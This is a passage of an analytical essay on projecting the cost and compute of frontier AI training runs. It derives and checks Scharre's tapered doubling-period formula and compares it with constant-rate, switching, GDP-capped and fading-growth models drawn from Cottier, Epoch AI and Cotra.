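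Much of the change again comes from the sample, as this table shows.

| Models behind the compute trend | Compute growth per year | Price-performance growth per year | Cost growth per year | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, 2015–2023 (Scharre) | 3.3x | 1.39x | 2.4x | 9.7 months |
| Frontier models since 2018, AlphaGo kept in | 3.3x | 1.49x | 2.2x | 10.3 months |
| Frontier models since 2018, AlphaGo left out | 4.2x | 1.49x | 2.8x | 8.0 months |
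| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 1.49x | 3.4x | 6.9 months |

The last row is the best fit for a projection from 2026, since the most expensive models are now language models. Its growth rate may still be a little too high, because language models spent the first part of that period catching up with the largest systems of other kinds.

The price-performance figure also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI calculated it from the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, dividing their combined performance by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With compute growing 5x a year, the slow period alone would give a T0 of 5.4 months, and the fast period about 9 months. A short window is therefore a poor basis for estimating T0, and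 even these three years cover little more than one change of chip generation.

A longer record suggests that 1.49x may be slightly high. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that from the mid-2000s to 2025, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit number formats and every 1.67 years in 32-bit ones, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Subtracting price growth from speed growth implies that price-performance doubled every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits, compared with every 1.7 years in Epoch AI's recent figure. Using 2.0 years instead of 1.7 would shorten T0 by about a quarter of a month, so this input matters much less than the compute trend.

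Growth in chip-hours provides another check on the doubling time. Epoch AI breaks down compute growth since 2018 into 1.41x a year from faster chips, 1.69x from using more chips and 1.53x from longer runs. Together, the last two increase chip-hours 2.6x a year. If chip prices also rise 15% a year (doubling every 5.03 years), cost grows about 3.0x a year and doubles every 7.6 months. This trend is vulnerable because it relies partly on longer runs. A 100-day run that lengthens 1.53x a year would take nearly a year after three years, and few developers would want to wait that long for a model that newer chips could train faster.

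Company budgets are a rougher guide, but they are growing at similar rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI.

A T0 of about 7 months is a reasonable central value for a projection that starts in 2026, and the range worth testing is 6 to 10 months. Reproducing Scharre's dates still requires a T0 of 9.7 months.

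### Testing whether a slowdown is already visible

If the doubling period has been lengthening, the points on a logarithmic chart should follow a curve that flattens out. There are three simple ways to look for this:

- Split the period in two, fit a line to each part and compare the slopes.
- Add a squared term to the line. A negative coefficient means that growth is slowing.
- Fit a straight line and a bent one, and compare their errors after penalising the bent line for its extra parameters.

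The penalty matters because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of fitted parameters. Cross-validation is a stricter test, in which the analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the curve to the rest and measures how well it predicts the part left out.

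Epoch AI ran these comparisons on training compute up to May 2024. For notable models as a whole, no alternative clearly beat a straight line. For frontier models, a line with a bend in January 2018 lowered the BIC from 239 to 201 and was preferred in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Leaving out the two AlphaGo models reduced the BIC improvement to 21 points and nearly removed the gain in cross-validation, where the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51. Growth since the bend was 4.2x a year without the AlphaGo models and 3.3x with them.

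That bend differs from the slowdown Scharre has in mind, because budgets at large companies can't have been the limit in 2018, when the most expensive runs cost less than $1 million. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers had been using far less compute than was available and quickly increased their use, until further growth required large dedicated clusters.

The same tests work on costs. Epoch AI publishes cost estimates, rounded to one significant figure, for 59 large models from September 2016 to July 2025, and describes their growth as 2.4x a year. A line fitted to the 51 models released before 2024 also gives 2.4x. Adding the eight later models raises it to about 2.7x, which suggests that costs have grown faster recently.

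Splitting the list at the start of 2021 gives cost growth of 1.8x a year for the 26 earlier models and 5.8x for the 33 later ones. Two separate lines also have a better BIC than a single line, about −29 against −23. Taken literally, these fits mean that cost growth has accelerated sharply. Moving the split a year earlier gives 1.8x and 4.6x, and dropping the most expensive model, xAI's Grok 4, hardly changes the later growth rate.

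But the earlier part of the list mixes image classifiers and game-playing programs with language models, while almost every entry after 2022 is a large language model. AlphaGo also distorts this result, as removing its two entries raises the earlier slope from 1.8x to 2.2x. Growth looks steadier among the most expensive models. Their costs rose from $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $4 million for OpenAI Five, another game-playing system, in 2019, then to $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025. Costs grew 2.4x, 2.0x and 3.0x a year over those three intervals. Four points can't establish a trend, but they show no slowdown up to mid-2025.

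The full list could not have revealed a slowdown of the size Scharre assumes either, even if it had been under way for several years. If the doubling period lengthens by 1.5 months a year, it goes from 9.7 to 15.7 months in four years, and growth falls from 0.37 to 0.23 OOMs a year. The difference between the slopes of the two halves has a standard error of about 0.16 OOMs a year, which is larger than this drop of 0.14.

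A slowdown may appear sooner in chip sales. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If frontier training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest run's share of this new capacity doubles every year. Once developers can no longer increase that share, training compute can grow only about as fast as chip sales. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, cost would then grow 1.7x a year and double about every 16 months.

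## Projecting costs when the doubling period lengthens steadily

Scharre thinks it more reasonable to expect cost growth to slow gradually, as training runs become harder to afford, than to expect costs to keep doubling every few months until they hit a limit and stop rising. His tapered projection starts from the same figures as his constant-rate one, $50 million in 2022 and a doubling period of 9.7 months, but lengthens the doubling period by 1.5 months every year. The doubling period is therefore 11.2 months after one year and 12.7 months after two.

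The table gives his results in constant 2022 dollars, next to his constant-rate figures.

| Year | Doubling period with the taper | Cost with the taper | Cost at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 months | $220 million | $280 million |
| 2027 | 17 months | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2030 | 22 months | $4.3 billion | $50 billion |
| 2033 | 26 months | $12 billion | $600 billion |
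| 2036 | 31 months | $30 billion | $8 trillion |

He projects that costs will reach $1 billion by 2027, when the doubling period is 17 months; $10 billion by 2033, when it is 26 months; and $100 billion by 2041, when it is 38 months.

A steadily lengthening doubling period makes little difference at first, lowering the projected cost for 2024 by about a fifth. By 2030, the projection with constant growth is eleven times the one with slowing growth, and by 2036 it is about 270 times as large.

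### Deriving the formula

Scharre publishes these results without a formula. The derivation below reconstructs the calculation from the rule he states, and it works for any starting cost (C0), starting doubling period (T0) and rate of lengthening (k).

1. After t years, the doubling period in months is T(t) = T0 + kt.
2. Costs that double every T months go through 12/T doublings a year. In a very short time dt, measured in years, they go through 12 dt/(T0 + kt) doublings.
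3. Adding up all these short times from 0 to t gives an integral, which has a simple solution. The total number of doublings is N = (12/k) × ln(1 + kt/T0), where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. The cost is the starting cost doubled N times, so C(t) = C0 × 2^N.
5. To find when the cost reaches a level L, first work out how many doublings that takes, N = log2(L/C0). Then solve step 3 for t:

t = (T0/k) × (e^(kN/12) − 1)

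If k is very small, ln(1 + kt/T0) is almost equal to kt/T0, so N is almost equal to 12t/T0, the constant-rate formula. A spreadsheet needs that formula when k = 0, because the general one would divide by zero.

With Scharre's numbers, 12/k is 8 and T0/k is 6.47 years, so the two formulas become:

N = 8 × ln(1 + t/6.47)

t = 6.47 × (e^(N/8) − 1)

The $10 billion level is 7.64 doublings above the starting cost. Dividing 7.64 by 8 gives 0.955, and e^0.955 is 2.60. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 6.47 gives 10.3 years.

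### Checking it against the published figures

For the five years in the table, the formula gives $223 million, $1.20 billion, $4.35 billion, $12.4 billion and $29.8 billion. Each is within about 3% of Scharre's rounded figure. The crossing times also fit:

| Cost level | Doublings from $50 million | Years at a constant rate | Years with the taper | Doubling period on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
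| $1 billion | 4.32 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 16.6 months |
| $10 billion | 7.64 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 25.2 months |
| $100 billion | 10.97 | 8.9 | 19.0 | 38.2 months |
| $1 trillion | 14.29 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 57.9 months |

Nineteen years from 2022 is 2041, Scharre's date for $100 billion. He gives 2033 for $10 billion, though 10.3 years from the start of 2022 is the spring of 2032, because he works in whole years. The formula gives $8.9 billion for 2032 and $12.4 billion for 2033, so 2033 is the first year in his series with a cost above $10 billion. His doubling period of 26 months is also the value for 2033, about a month longer than when costs pass $10 billion.

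The lengthening doubling period delays when training costs reach $1 billion by about one year, $10 billion by about four years and $100 billion by about ten years. The delay grows because higher costs take more doublings to reach, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### Two mistakes that are easy to make

The first mistake is to put the current doubling period into the constant-rate formula, so that the cost after t years is C0 × 2^(12t/T(t)). This applies the final year's slow growth to all the earlier years, when the cost grows faster. For 2041 it gives $3.1 billion instead of $100 billion. The exponent also never exceeds 12/k, which is 8 here, so the projected cost levels off below $12.8 billion, or 256 times the starting cost. When the doubling period lengthens steadily, the cost has no ceiling, so a projection that assumes steady lengthening but still levels off probably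 contains this error.

The second is to let the doubling period jump once a year. If it stays at 9.7 months for the whole first year and then jumps to 11.2 months, the cost grows throughout each year at the pace of that year's first day, which is too fast. The projected cost in 2036 is then $40 billion instead of $30 billion, and it reaches $100 billion about 17 months early. Starting the first year at 11.2 months makes growth too slow, so the projected cost in 2036 falls to $22 billion and reaches $100 billion 18 months late.

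Scharre's figures match neither version, so his doubling period must lengthen continuously. A year-by-year calculation that uses the doubling period at the middle of each year (10.45 months, then 11.95, and so on) gives a cost within 1% of the exact answer up to 2036.

### Cost as a power of time

The formula for cost can be rewritten without N:

C(t) = C0 × (1 + kt/T0)^p, where p = 12 × ln 2/k

With k = 1.5, the exponent p is about 5.5, so Scharre's projected cost is proportional to the 5.5th power of the number of years since mid-2015. This is power-law growth rather than exponential growth, because time is in the base and the exponent is fixed.

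If you run the rule backwards, the doubling period and the cost both shrink to zero in mid-2015. The date has no other significance. The formula therefore can't describe the history of training costs, only costs after the slowdown begins.

Each doubling takes about 13% longer than the one before, because e^(k/12) is 1.133. The first takes 10.3 months, slightly more than 9.7 because the period is already lengthening. The fifth takes 17 months and the eighth 25 months. The eleventh takes 36 months and brings the cost to just over $100 billion. Each tenfold rise takes about 51% longer than the one before: 5.7 years from $1 billion to $10 billion, 8.7 years from $10 billion to $100 billion, and 13.1 years from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

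The growth rate approaches zero without ever reaching it, but the cost still eventually passes any level. It reaches $23 trillion, the size of the US economy that Scharre uses for comparison, in 2083. If the economy grows by 1.8% a year, the cost overtakes it in about 2104. With a constant growth rate in cost, the crossing would come in 2037. Slowing the growth delays the crossing by decades but doesn't prevent it, so the formula is unsuitable for projecting costs in the distant future.

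### The same curve in other fields

Economists and epidemiologists already use this curve. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue that economists too often treat exponential growth and stagnation as the only two possibilities. They describe a family of paths between the two, where the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to its own size. The constant of proportionality, called the "damping coefficient", is zero for exponential growth, infinite for stagnation, and 1/p, or 0.18, for Scharre's taper.

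Groth and colleagues also fitted their formula to post-war output per person in a sample of rich countries and found coefficients from 0.17 for the UK to 1.43 for Germany. These fits show that real quantities can follow such a curve for decades, though they have no bearing on what AI companies will spend. The formula breaks down when extended far enough into the past, but Groth and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since a pattern of growth may apply only to a particular period.

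Their second way of writing the curve is more useful here, because it contains no date:

yearly increase in cost = constant × C^(1 − 1/p)

In Scharre's taper, the yearly increase in cost is proportional to the cost raised to the power 0.82. If the exponent were 1, the yearly increase would be ten times as large when the cost was ten times as high, and growth would be exponential. With 0.82, the increase is only 6.6 times as large. The slowdown can therefore be understood as an effect of size, with the doubling period lengthening by 51% whenever the cost rises tenfold, from 16.6 months at $1 billion to 25.2 months at $10 billion and 38.2 months at $100 billion.

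The taper lengthens the doubling period as time passes, but a rule that lengthens it as the cost rises gives exactly the same curve. The taper can therefore be justified by the difficulty of raising larger sums, even though the passing of time doesn't itself make anything harder to pay for.

The two rules give different results once actual costs differ from the projection. Suppose the largest run in 2030 costs $43 billion instead of $4.3 billion. The doubling period that year is still 22 months under the calendar rule, but 33 months under the size rule. Anyone updating the projection with new data therefore has to choose between them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* links the slowdown to size and estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. This estimate applies more to a company's total stock of computers than to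 a single run.

Epidemiologists use the size version to describe outbreaks that spread a little more slowly than exponentially. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated 500 outbreaks with an exponent of 0.96, much closer to exponential growth than Scharre's 0.82. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days of each outbreak, and its forecasts for the next 15 quickly diverged from the simulation. They also warn that early data may not be enough to tell the two kinds of growth apart. Training costs have the same problem, since the existing estimates are too scattered to reveal a taper of the size Scharre assumes. An exponential could fit those estimates well and still be badly wrong when extended for ten years.

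### The effect on training compute

Scharre converts his projected costs into compute by assuming that price-performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years:

compute(t) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP × C(t)/C0 × 2^(t/2.1)

At a constant growth rate, training compute reaches about 1,000 times GPT-4's in 2028, at a cost of around $10 billion. With a steadily lengthening doubling period, it reaches that level in 2030. The formula gives a delay of 1.9 years.

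The later run also costs less, at $4.3 billion, because two more years of chip improvement cut the cost of the same compute by about half. The exact taper therefore matters less to a policymaker who wants to know when models of a certain size will arrive than to one who wants to know when a run will cost $100 billion.

In 2022, most of the growth in compute comes from spending. As the cost doubling period lengthens, spending contributes less, and in 2032 the period reaches 25.2 months, matching that of price-performance. From then on, better chips add more to compute growth than bigger budgets do. Compute doubles about every 12 months in 2030 and every 15 months in 2041.

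Chips may improve faster than Scharre assumes. Epoch AI reports a more recent pace, with price-performance doubling every 1.7 years. At that pace, if costs followed the same path, the 1,000-fold level would be reached about nine months earlier, around the start of 2029.

### If chips stop improving

Scharre doubts that hardware will keep improving at the same rate, so he also considers a scenario in which gains begin to slow in 2027 and stop by 2035. He says price-performance would end up at about the same level as if gains had stopped abruptly in 2031. This holds if the rate of improvement falls linearly to zero over those eight years, because the total improvement then equals four years at the full rate.

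The table compares the results. The middle column comes from the formula above, and the other two are Scharre's own figures.

| Year | Constant cost growth, chips keep improving | Tapered cost growth, chips keep improving | Tapered cost growth, chip gains fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
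| 2033 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 8.1 × 10^28 |
| 2036 | 3.5 × 10^32 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^29 |

Fading chip gains hardly affect the first milestone, as compute in 2030 is still about 900 times GPT-4's, but by 2036 they reduce compute by a factor of six. Compute reaches 10,000 times GPT-4's in late 2029 at a constant growth rate, in early 2033 with the taper alone, and around 2036 with both the taper and the hardware limit.

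Scharre's dates for the limit come from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 analysis of 1,948 graphics chips. It attributes almost all past gains in speed to smaller transistors and more cores, the units that do the arithmetic. Transistors can't shrink much below the size of a silicon atom, and each core needs a minimum number of transistors. The model's median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033.

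That model may be a poor guide to training costs for three reasons. It predicts the speed of chips, while Scharre needs speed per dollar, which could keep rising after speed levels off if chips became cheaper. It measures 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores, the specialised circuits that perform most of the computation in AI training. It also doesn't account for the possibility of stacking circuits in three dimensions.

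Chips sold since then show no sign of the limit yet. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Another study Scharre cites, based on energy efficiency, puts the physical limit in the mid-2040s, after his projection ends.

His cost figures are the same whether or not chips stop improving. That is a strong assumption, because developers would probably change their spending. They might spend more to keep compute growing, or less because each extra dollar would buy less than they had expected. The hardware variant therefore shows only how much compute a fixed series of budgets would buy.

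Scharre also estimates "effective compute", which multiplies raw compute by the gains from better algorithms. He assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months throughout. With the taper and the hardware limit, effective compute reaches about 3 million times GPT-4's level in 2030 and 10 billion times in 2036. Between 2033 and 2036, raw compute grows only 2.6-fold, while algorithmic efficiency grows almost 20-fold. Most of the projected progress in the 2030s therefore depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement, which the taper doesn't change. Scharre admits that the actual rate could be higher or lower. Researchers might work harder on algorithms once compute became scarce, or they might make slower progress because they learn much of what they know from ever-larger experiments.

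### How much an arbitrary rate can tell us

Scharre offers no data for choosing 1.5 months over any other value, and an appendix gives results for a few alternatives. Since the rate is arbitrary by his own account, citing 2041 as the CNAS forecast for a $100 billion training run would misuse his work.

Scharre's summary chart draws a 95% interval around the tapered cost line, which can encourage readers to mistake the line for a statistical estimate. He gives confidence intervals for the growth rate and for GPT-4's cost, but he assigns no probabilities to different values of k, the slowdown parameter. An interval based on his figures therefore can't include uncertainty about the slowdown.

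The projection is still useful because it shows that unsustainable growth can continue for years. People often assume it is about to stop. With a modest taper, costs rise another 2,000-fold from their 2022 level over 19 years, without a sudden break and while remaining tiny compared with the economy. One example is enough to show that this is possible, even without a well-supported value of k. Scharre concludes only that costs and compute could plausibly keep growing for another 10 to 15 years, more slowly than now.

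The compute projection is also more dependable than the projected dates for reaching each cost level. Training compute reaches 1,000 times GPT-4's in only eight years, so the slowdown has little time to build up, and better chips make up for part of the reduced spending. The $100 billion date depends on the assumed trend holding for 19 years.

Another weakness is that the slowdown begins earlier than Scharre's reasoning supports. He expects growth to slow because costs will approach what private companies can afford, which he puts at tens of billions of dollars. But his doubling period starts lengthening immediately, at $50 million. By the time a run costs $1 billion, still far below that limit, growth has already slowed from 136% a year to about 65%.

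The doubling period could instead stay at 9.7 months until costs reach $1 billion, and only then start to lengthen by 1.5 months a year. Costs would reach $1 billion after 3.5 years, and the remaining 6.64 doublings to $100 billion would take 6.47 × (e^(6.64/8) − 1), or 8.4 years. The $100 billion run would then arrive in late 2033, about seven years earlier than in Scharre's version, which has the same starting cost, initial growth and rate of lengthening.

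## Other ways to model the slowdown

Scharre's rule adds the same number of months to the doubling period every year. Some other forecasters lower the growth rate once and keep it there, some switch from a fast rate to a slow one, and some set a maximum for spending. A forecaster could also shrink the growth rate by a fixed percentage each year. This gives almost the same projections as Scharre's rule at first, but the projected costs never pass a certain level.

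### A lower constant rate

The easiest way to allow for a slowdown is to ignore its timing. The forecaster keeps the exponential formula and picks a growth rate below today's, as an average over fast years and slow ones. With g as the growth rate in OOMs a year and L as the level of interest:

C(t) = C0 × 10^(gt)

crossing year = starting year + (log10 L − log10 C0) / g

Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI used this formula to estimate when a training run would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. He first extended the existing trend. Google's Minerva, the most expensive model in his data, cost an estimated $3.27 million in mid-2022, and costs were growing by 0.49 OOMs a year:

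2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) / 0.49 = 2032.4

His preferred forecast starts from $380 million in 2025, grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and reaches that level in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. He also gives an "independent impression", in which he defers less to other forecasters. It starts from $200 million, grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the same level in 2036 (2032 to 2065).

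Cottier lowered the growth rate from 0.49 to 0.2 OOMs a year mostly by judgement. He first combined the trend for all systems with the much flatter one for large-scale systems, which gave 0.39. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion by about 2035. He put the chance of this at more than 10% but not more than 50%, because a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, was unlikely to spend most of a year's revenue on one model. So he cut the 0.39 rate by a quarter, to about 0.3. For his preferred forecast he cut it by half instead, to about 0.2, deferring more to a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, described below. He says he chose the size of the cut by intuition.

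One of his inputs, the flat large-scale trend that lowered 0.49 to 0.39, was mainly an artefact of how the study chose the large-scale systems. Halving 0.49 instead of 0.39 gives 0.245, which makes the $233 billion run happen about two and a half years earlier.

The formula puts Cottier's preferred forecast at the end of 2038, while his published date is 2040. He noticed a gap of about a year and suspected that it came from the random sampling behind his published dates. Sampling could well have this effect, because a low growth rate delays the crossing more than a high one brings it forward. Starting from $380 million, costs take 14 years to reach the threshold at 0.2 OOMs a year, 9 years at 0.3 and 28 years at 0.1. This is also why his interval runs 22 years past the central date but only 7 years before it.

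A lower constant rate suits a forecaster who cares about the cost at one distant date, not the path to it. Cottier himself expected growth to exceed 0.3 OOMs a year for some period of two to five years. If costs start at Scharre's $50 million in 2022 and grow by 0.2 OOMs a year, they stay below Scharre's tapering projection until late 2035, when both reach about $27 billion, and are higher after that.

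If the chosen rate is too low, actual costs soon exceed the projection. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Their median answers imply that the cost of the largest run doubles every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. The estimated cost of Grok 4 was already higher than that in 2025. Many of the participants had simply applied a modest multiplier to current costs.

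### A switch from fast growth to slow

A switching model has two doubling periods, T1 and T2, and a switch after s years:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(12t/T1) until the switch

C(t) = C(s) × 2^(12(t − s)/T2) after it

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla applied this idea to training compute. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every six months for another 8, 12 or 18 years, then return to the older trend of doubling about every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law (the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip). They call the results projections, not predictions.

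| Scenario | Weight | Time for computation to get ten times cheaper | Years of fast growth | Years added by specialised chips | Spending growth over the other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 75% | 12 years | 8 | about 0 | 14,000x |
| Middle | 20% | 7 years | 12 | 3 | 14,000x |
| Bullish | 5% | 4 years | 18 | 6 | 17,000x |

The last column is calculated from the others. Compute that doubles every six months grows 4x a year. In the bearish scenario, computation gets 1.21 times cheaper each year, so spending has to grow 3.3x a year, or about 14,000-fold in eight years.

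Spending grows by nearly the same amount in all three scenarios, and the fast trend lasts longer in the bullish one because hardware improves faster. A cost projection that uses the bullish scenario's 18 years of fast growth therefore has to use its hardware assumptions too. With Scharre's doubling period of 9.7 months, 18 years of fast growth would raise the cost of a training run from $50 million to $250 trillion.

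After the switch, cost growth almost stops. Subtracting Scharre's price-performance trend from a 20-month doubling period for compute gives:

1/20 − 1/25.2 = 0.0500 − 0.0397 = 0.0103 = 1/97

Costs then rise 9% a year, doubling every 97 months, or about eight years. Cheaper hardware accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in compute. The rate of cost growth is very sensitive to the hardware trend because it is the small difference between the growth rates of compute and price-performance. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Cottier assumed in 2023, costs double every five years. If it improves 1.49x a year, the recent pace, costs take about 40 years to double.

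Compute growth slows less than this in the figures that Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla published. Their median grows by 0.28 OOMs a year between 2040 and 2060, compared with 0.18 for a 20-month doubling period. One likely reason is that they averaged the 20-month figure with a growth rate fitted to models from before deep learning. Another is that their switch is gradual and its date varies between simulations. With Scharre's hardware trend and compute growth of 0.28 OOMs a year, costs still double about every two years, so the near-standstill in costs depends on compute growth returning fully to a 20-month doubling period.

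Their gradual switch blends the two growth rates:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w), where w = e^(−t²/(2s²))

The weight w starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The article describes it as one half at the switching date, but the formula gives 0.61. The article's final formula multiplies the current growth rate by all the time elapsed since 2022, which would apply late, slow growth to the early years. Anyone reusing the method can avoid this error by adding up the growth year by year. The published figures grow too fast in the 2030s to have been calculated with the formula as written.

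A switch suits a forecaster who can name what will end the fast phase, such as a budget running out, and roughly when. However, it makes the projected dates for costs just beyond the switch extremely sensitive to its timing. With Scharre's starting values and a sudden switch at the start of 2030, a run costs $48 billion at the switch and $100 billion in 2038. Moving the switch a year earlier delays the $100 billion run to 2047, while moving it a year later brings the run forward to 2030, before the switch.

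### A cap tied to the size of the economy

The most influential capped projection is Cotra's. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy profoundly. The spending part of the model needs a growth rate and a maximum share of GDP, f:

C(t) = the smaller of C0 × 2^(12t/T) and f × GDP(t)

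This projection, in which growth slows abruptly, is a simplified version of Cotra's model. In her model, the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows with GDP, at 3% a year.

Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasoning for the growth rate. Cotra assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the developer then had a real chance of building transformative AI. The biggest technology companies each held $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash and had market values close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value, so a project could cost hundreds of billions by 2040. A project's total cost might be 2–10 times the cost of compute for its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself.

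Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.64 doublings of 2.26 years each. Cotra rounded this doubling period to "about two years", the value that Cottier and Scharre both attribute to the report, while Hadshar's comparison lists 2.5 years. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, costs reach $100 billion in 2038 with a two-year doubling period and in 2041 with 2.5 years, compared with Cotra's 2040.

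In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra wrote that a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become a little less likely. The original dollar figures are based on cloud rental prices, which are about twice the amortised cost on average. Halving the cost of a run means that costs reach each threshold one doubling time later, which is two years in Cotra's projection.

The 1% cap is based on the cost of government megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. The same shares of GDP today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

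The cap is less strict than it looks because it applies only to the final run. If a whole project costs 2–10 times its final run, a run at the cap of 1% of a year's GDP implies a project costing 2–10% of GDP. The low end of that range is close to the cost of the Manhattan Project, but most of it is above the cost of Apollo. The cap is looser still if it applies to amortised cost, because the cluster used for a run is worth roughly 11–20 times the run's amortised cost. A run costing 1% of GDP would therefore need hardware worth 11–20% of GDP.

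A cap this high has no effect on the dates that people usually quote. One per cent of a $23 trillion economy is $230 billion, so costs pass $100 billion before they hit it. With Scharre's starting values and no other slowdown, the $100 billion run still arrives in late 2030, and the cap stops the rise in 2032 at about $310 billion. Rounding off the corner helps only slightly. One common way is to take

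C(t) = 1 / (1/E(t) + 1/M(t))

where E is the uncapped cost and M is the cap. This delays the $100 billion run by about six months. In Cotra's projection, the two-year doubling period does nearly all the work before 2040, and a reader who disagrees with the $100 billion date should argue with that.

A cap on cost suits projections into the distant future, because any model without one eventually has a single training run costing more than the whole economy produces. It also suits a forecaster who has evidence that the limit is lower than that. For example, if no single company could ever spend more than $20 billion on a run, the cap alone would rule out a $100 billion run.

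### A growth rate that fades towards a ceiling

The fourth form shrinks the growth rate by the same percentage every year. Let r0 be the starting growth rate in doublings a year, and h the half-life of the growth rate, meaning the number of years it takes to halve. After t years, the rate is r0 × 2^(−t/h). Adding up the growth from the start gives the total number of doublings:

N(t) = (r0 × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

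The second bracket rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so the total number of doublings has a limit:

Nmax = r0 × h / ln 2

ceiling = C0 × 2^Nmax

If the ceiling is above level L, costs reach L after

t = −h × log2(1 − N/Nmax)

where N is log2(L/C0), as before. Statisticians call this a Gompertz curve.

With Scharre's doubling period of 9.7 months, r0 is 1.237 doublings per year and Nmax is 1.785h doublings. Costs must double 10.97 times to rise from $50 million to $100 billion, so they never reach $100 billion if the growth rate halves in less than about 6.1 years. Reaching $10 billion takes 7.64 doublings, which never happens if the rate halves in less than about 4.3 years.

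| Half-life of the growth rate | Yearly fall in the growth rate | Ceiling | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16% | $7 billion | never | never |
| 5 years | 13% | $24 billion | 2036 | never |
| 6.5 years | 10% | $155 billion | 2032 | 2049 |
| 8 years | 8% | $990 billion | 2030 | 2038 |
| 10 years | 7% | $12 trillion | 2030 | 2035 |

Each extra year of half-life raises the cost ceiling about 3.4-fold. Nobody can measure the half-life to within a year from existing data, so a ceiling derived this way is close to a guess. For example, changing the yearly fall in the growth rate from 8% to 13% lowers the ceiling from nearly $1 trillion to $24 billion per training run.

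Scharre's taper and a fading growth rate can project similar costs for several years and very different costs later. Lengthening a 9.7-month doubling period by 1.5 months a year cuts the growth rate by about 15% a year at first, the same initial slowdown as a growth rate that fades with a half-life of 4.5 years. After three years, Scharre's projection gives $410 million and the fading rate gives $390 million, a difference far too small to see in real cost estimates. After five years, they give $1.2 billion and $1.0 billion. But Scharre's projection passes $100 billion in 2041, while the other never exceeds $12.8 billion. They diverge because the taper's percentage slowdown weakens over time, while the fading rate's stays constant.

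In the formula, "growth rate" means the number of doublings a year, so half of 2.36x a year is 1.54x, a rise of 54%. If someone halves the percentage increase instead, from 136% to 68%, a half-life of 6.1 years gives a ceiling of about $600 billion rather than about $100 billion.

It is often more sensible to choose the ceiling, M, and work out the half-life:

h = ln 2 × log2(M/C0) / r0

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short reworking of Cotra's model, takes this approach. It starts from $10 million in 2020, with spending tripling every three years, and tries ceilings of $1 billion and $100 billion. These ceilings correspond to half-lives of about 9 and 17 years under the formula above. Choosing the ceiling at least makes the assumption easier to assess, because readers can judge whether anyone would ever pay $100 billion for a run, but few have a view on the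 half-life of a growth rate.

This form suits a forecaster who expects spending to level off gradually as it approaches a fixed limit. It is a poor choice for someone who thinks only that growth will slow, because it also assumes that spending has a limit, a much stronger claim that they may not intend.

### Every form from the same starting point

Each form in the table starts at $50 million at the beginning of 2022. All except the two lower constant rates start with a doubling period of 9.7 months. Cotra's two-year doubling period begins when a run costs $1 billion, which happens in mid-2025, matching the report's own starting point. Both caps assume a US economy of $23 trillion in 2022 that grows by 3% a year.

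| Form | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
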